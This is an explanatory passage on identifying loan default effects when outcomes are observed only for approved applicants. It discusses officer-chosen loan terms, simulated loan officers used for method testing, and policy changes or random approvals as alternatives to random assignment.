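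Loan officers must also affect default only through their decisions to approve or reject applicants. This is doubtful if they also set interest rates or loan sizes, since more expensive loans can cause defaults. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) discusses this problem in a 2017 study by Fisman and colleagues. That study used a bank's rotation of loan officers to measure the effect of officer and borrower belonging to the same cultural group. Such borrowers may be more likely to get a loan and may also get better terms, so comparing their repayment with that of other borrowers mixes the effect of approval decisions with the effect of loan terms.

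Some tests of methods that rely on multiple decision-makers avoid these difficulties by using simulated loan officers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts with 10,459 approved home loans whose outcomes are all known, randomly assigns each to one of ten simulated officers, and hides the outcomes of the loans they reject. This can show whether a method recovers the hidden outcomes, but a real lender had already approved everyone in the data.

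Arnold and colleagues suggest that changes in policy or prices could replace random assignment. For example, if a lender lowers its minimum credit score from 660 to 640, the new loans show how people between those scores repay, but not how people at 580 would. A lender that approved a small random sample of all its applicants would not need to extrapolate, because the sample would represent the whole pool, just as the cases of the judge who releases everyone represent all defendants.
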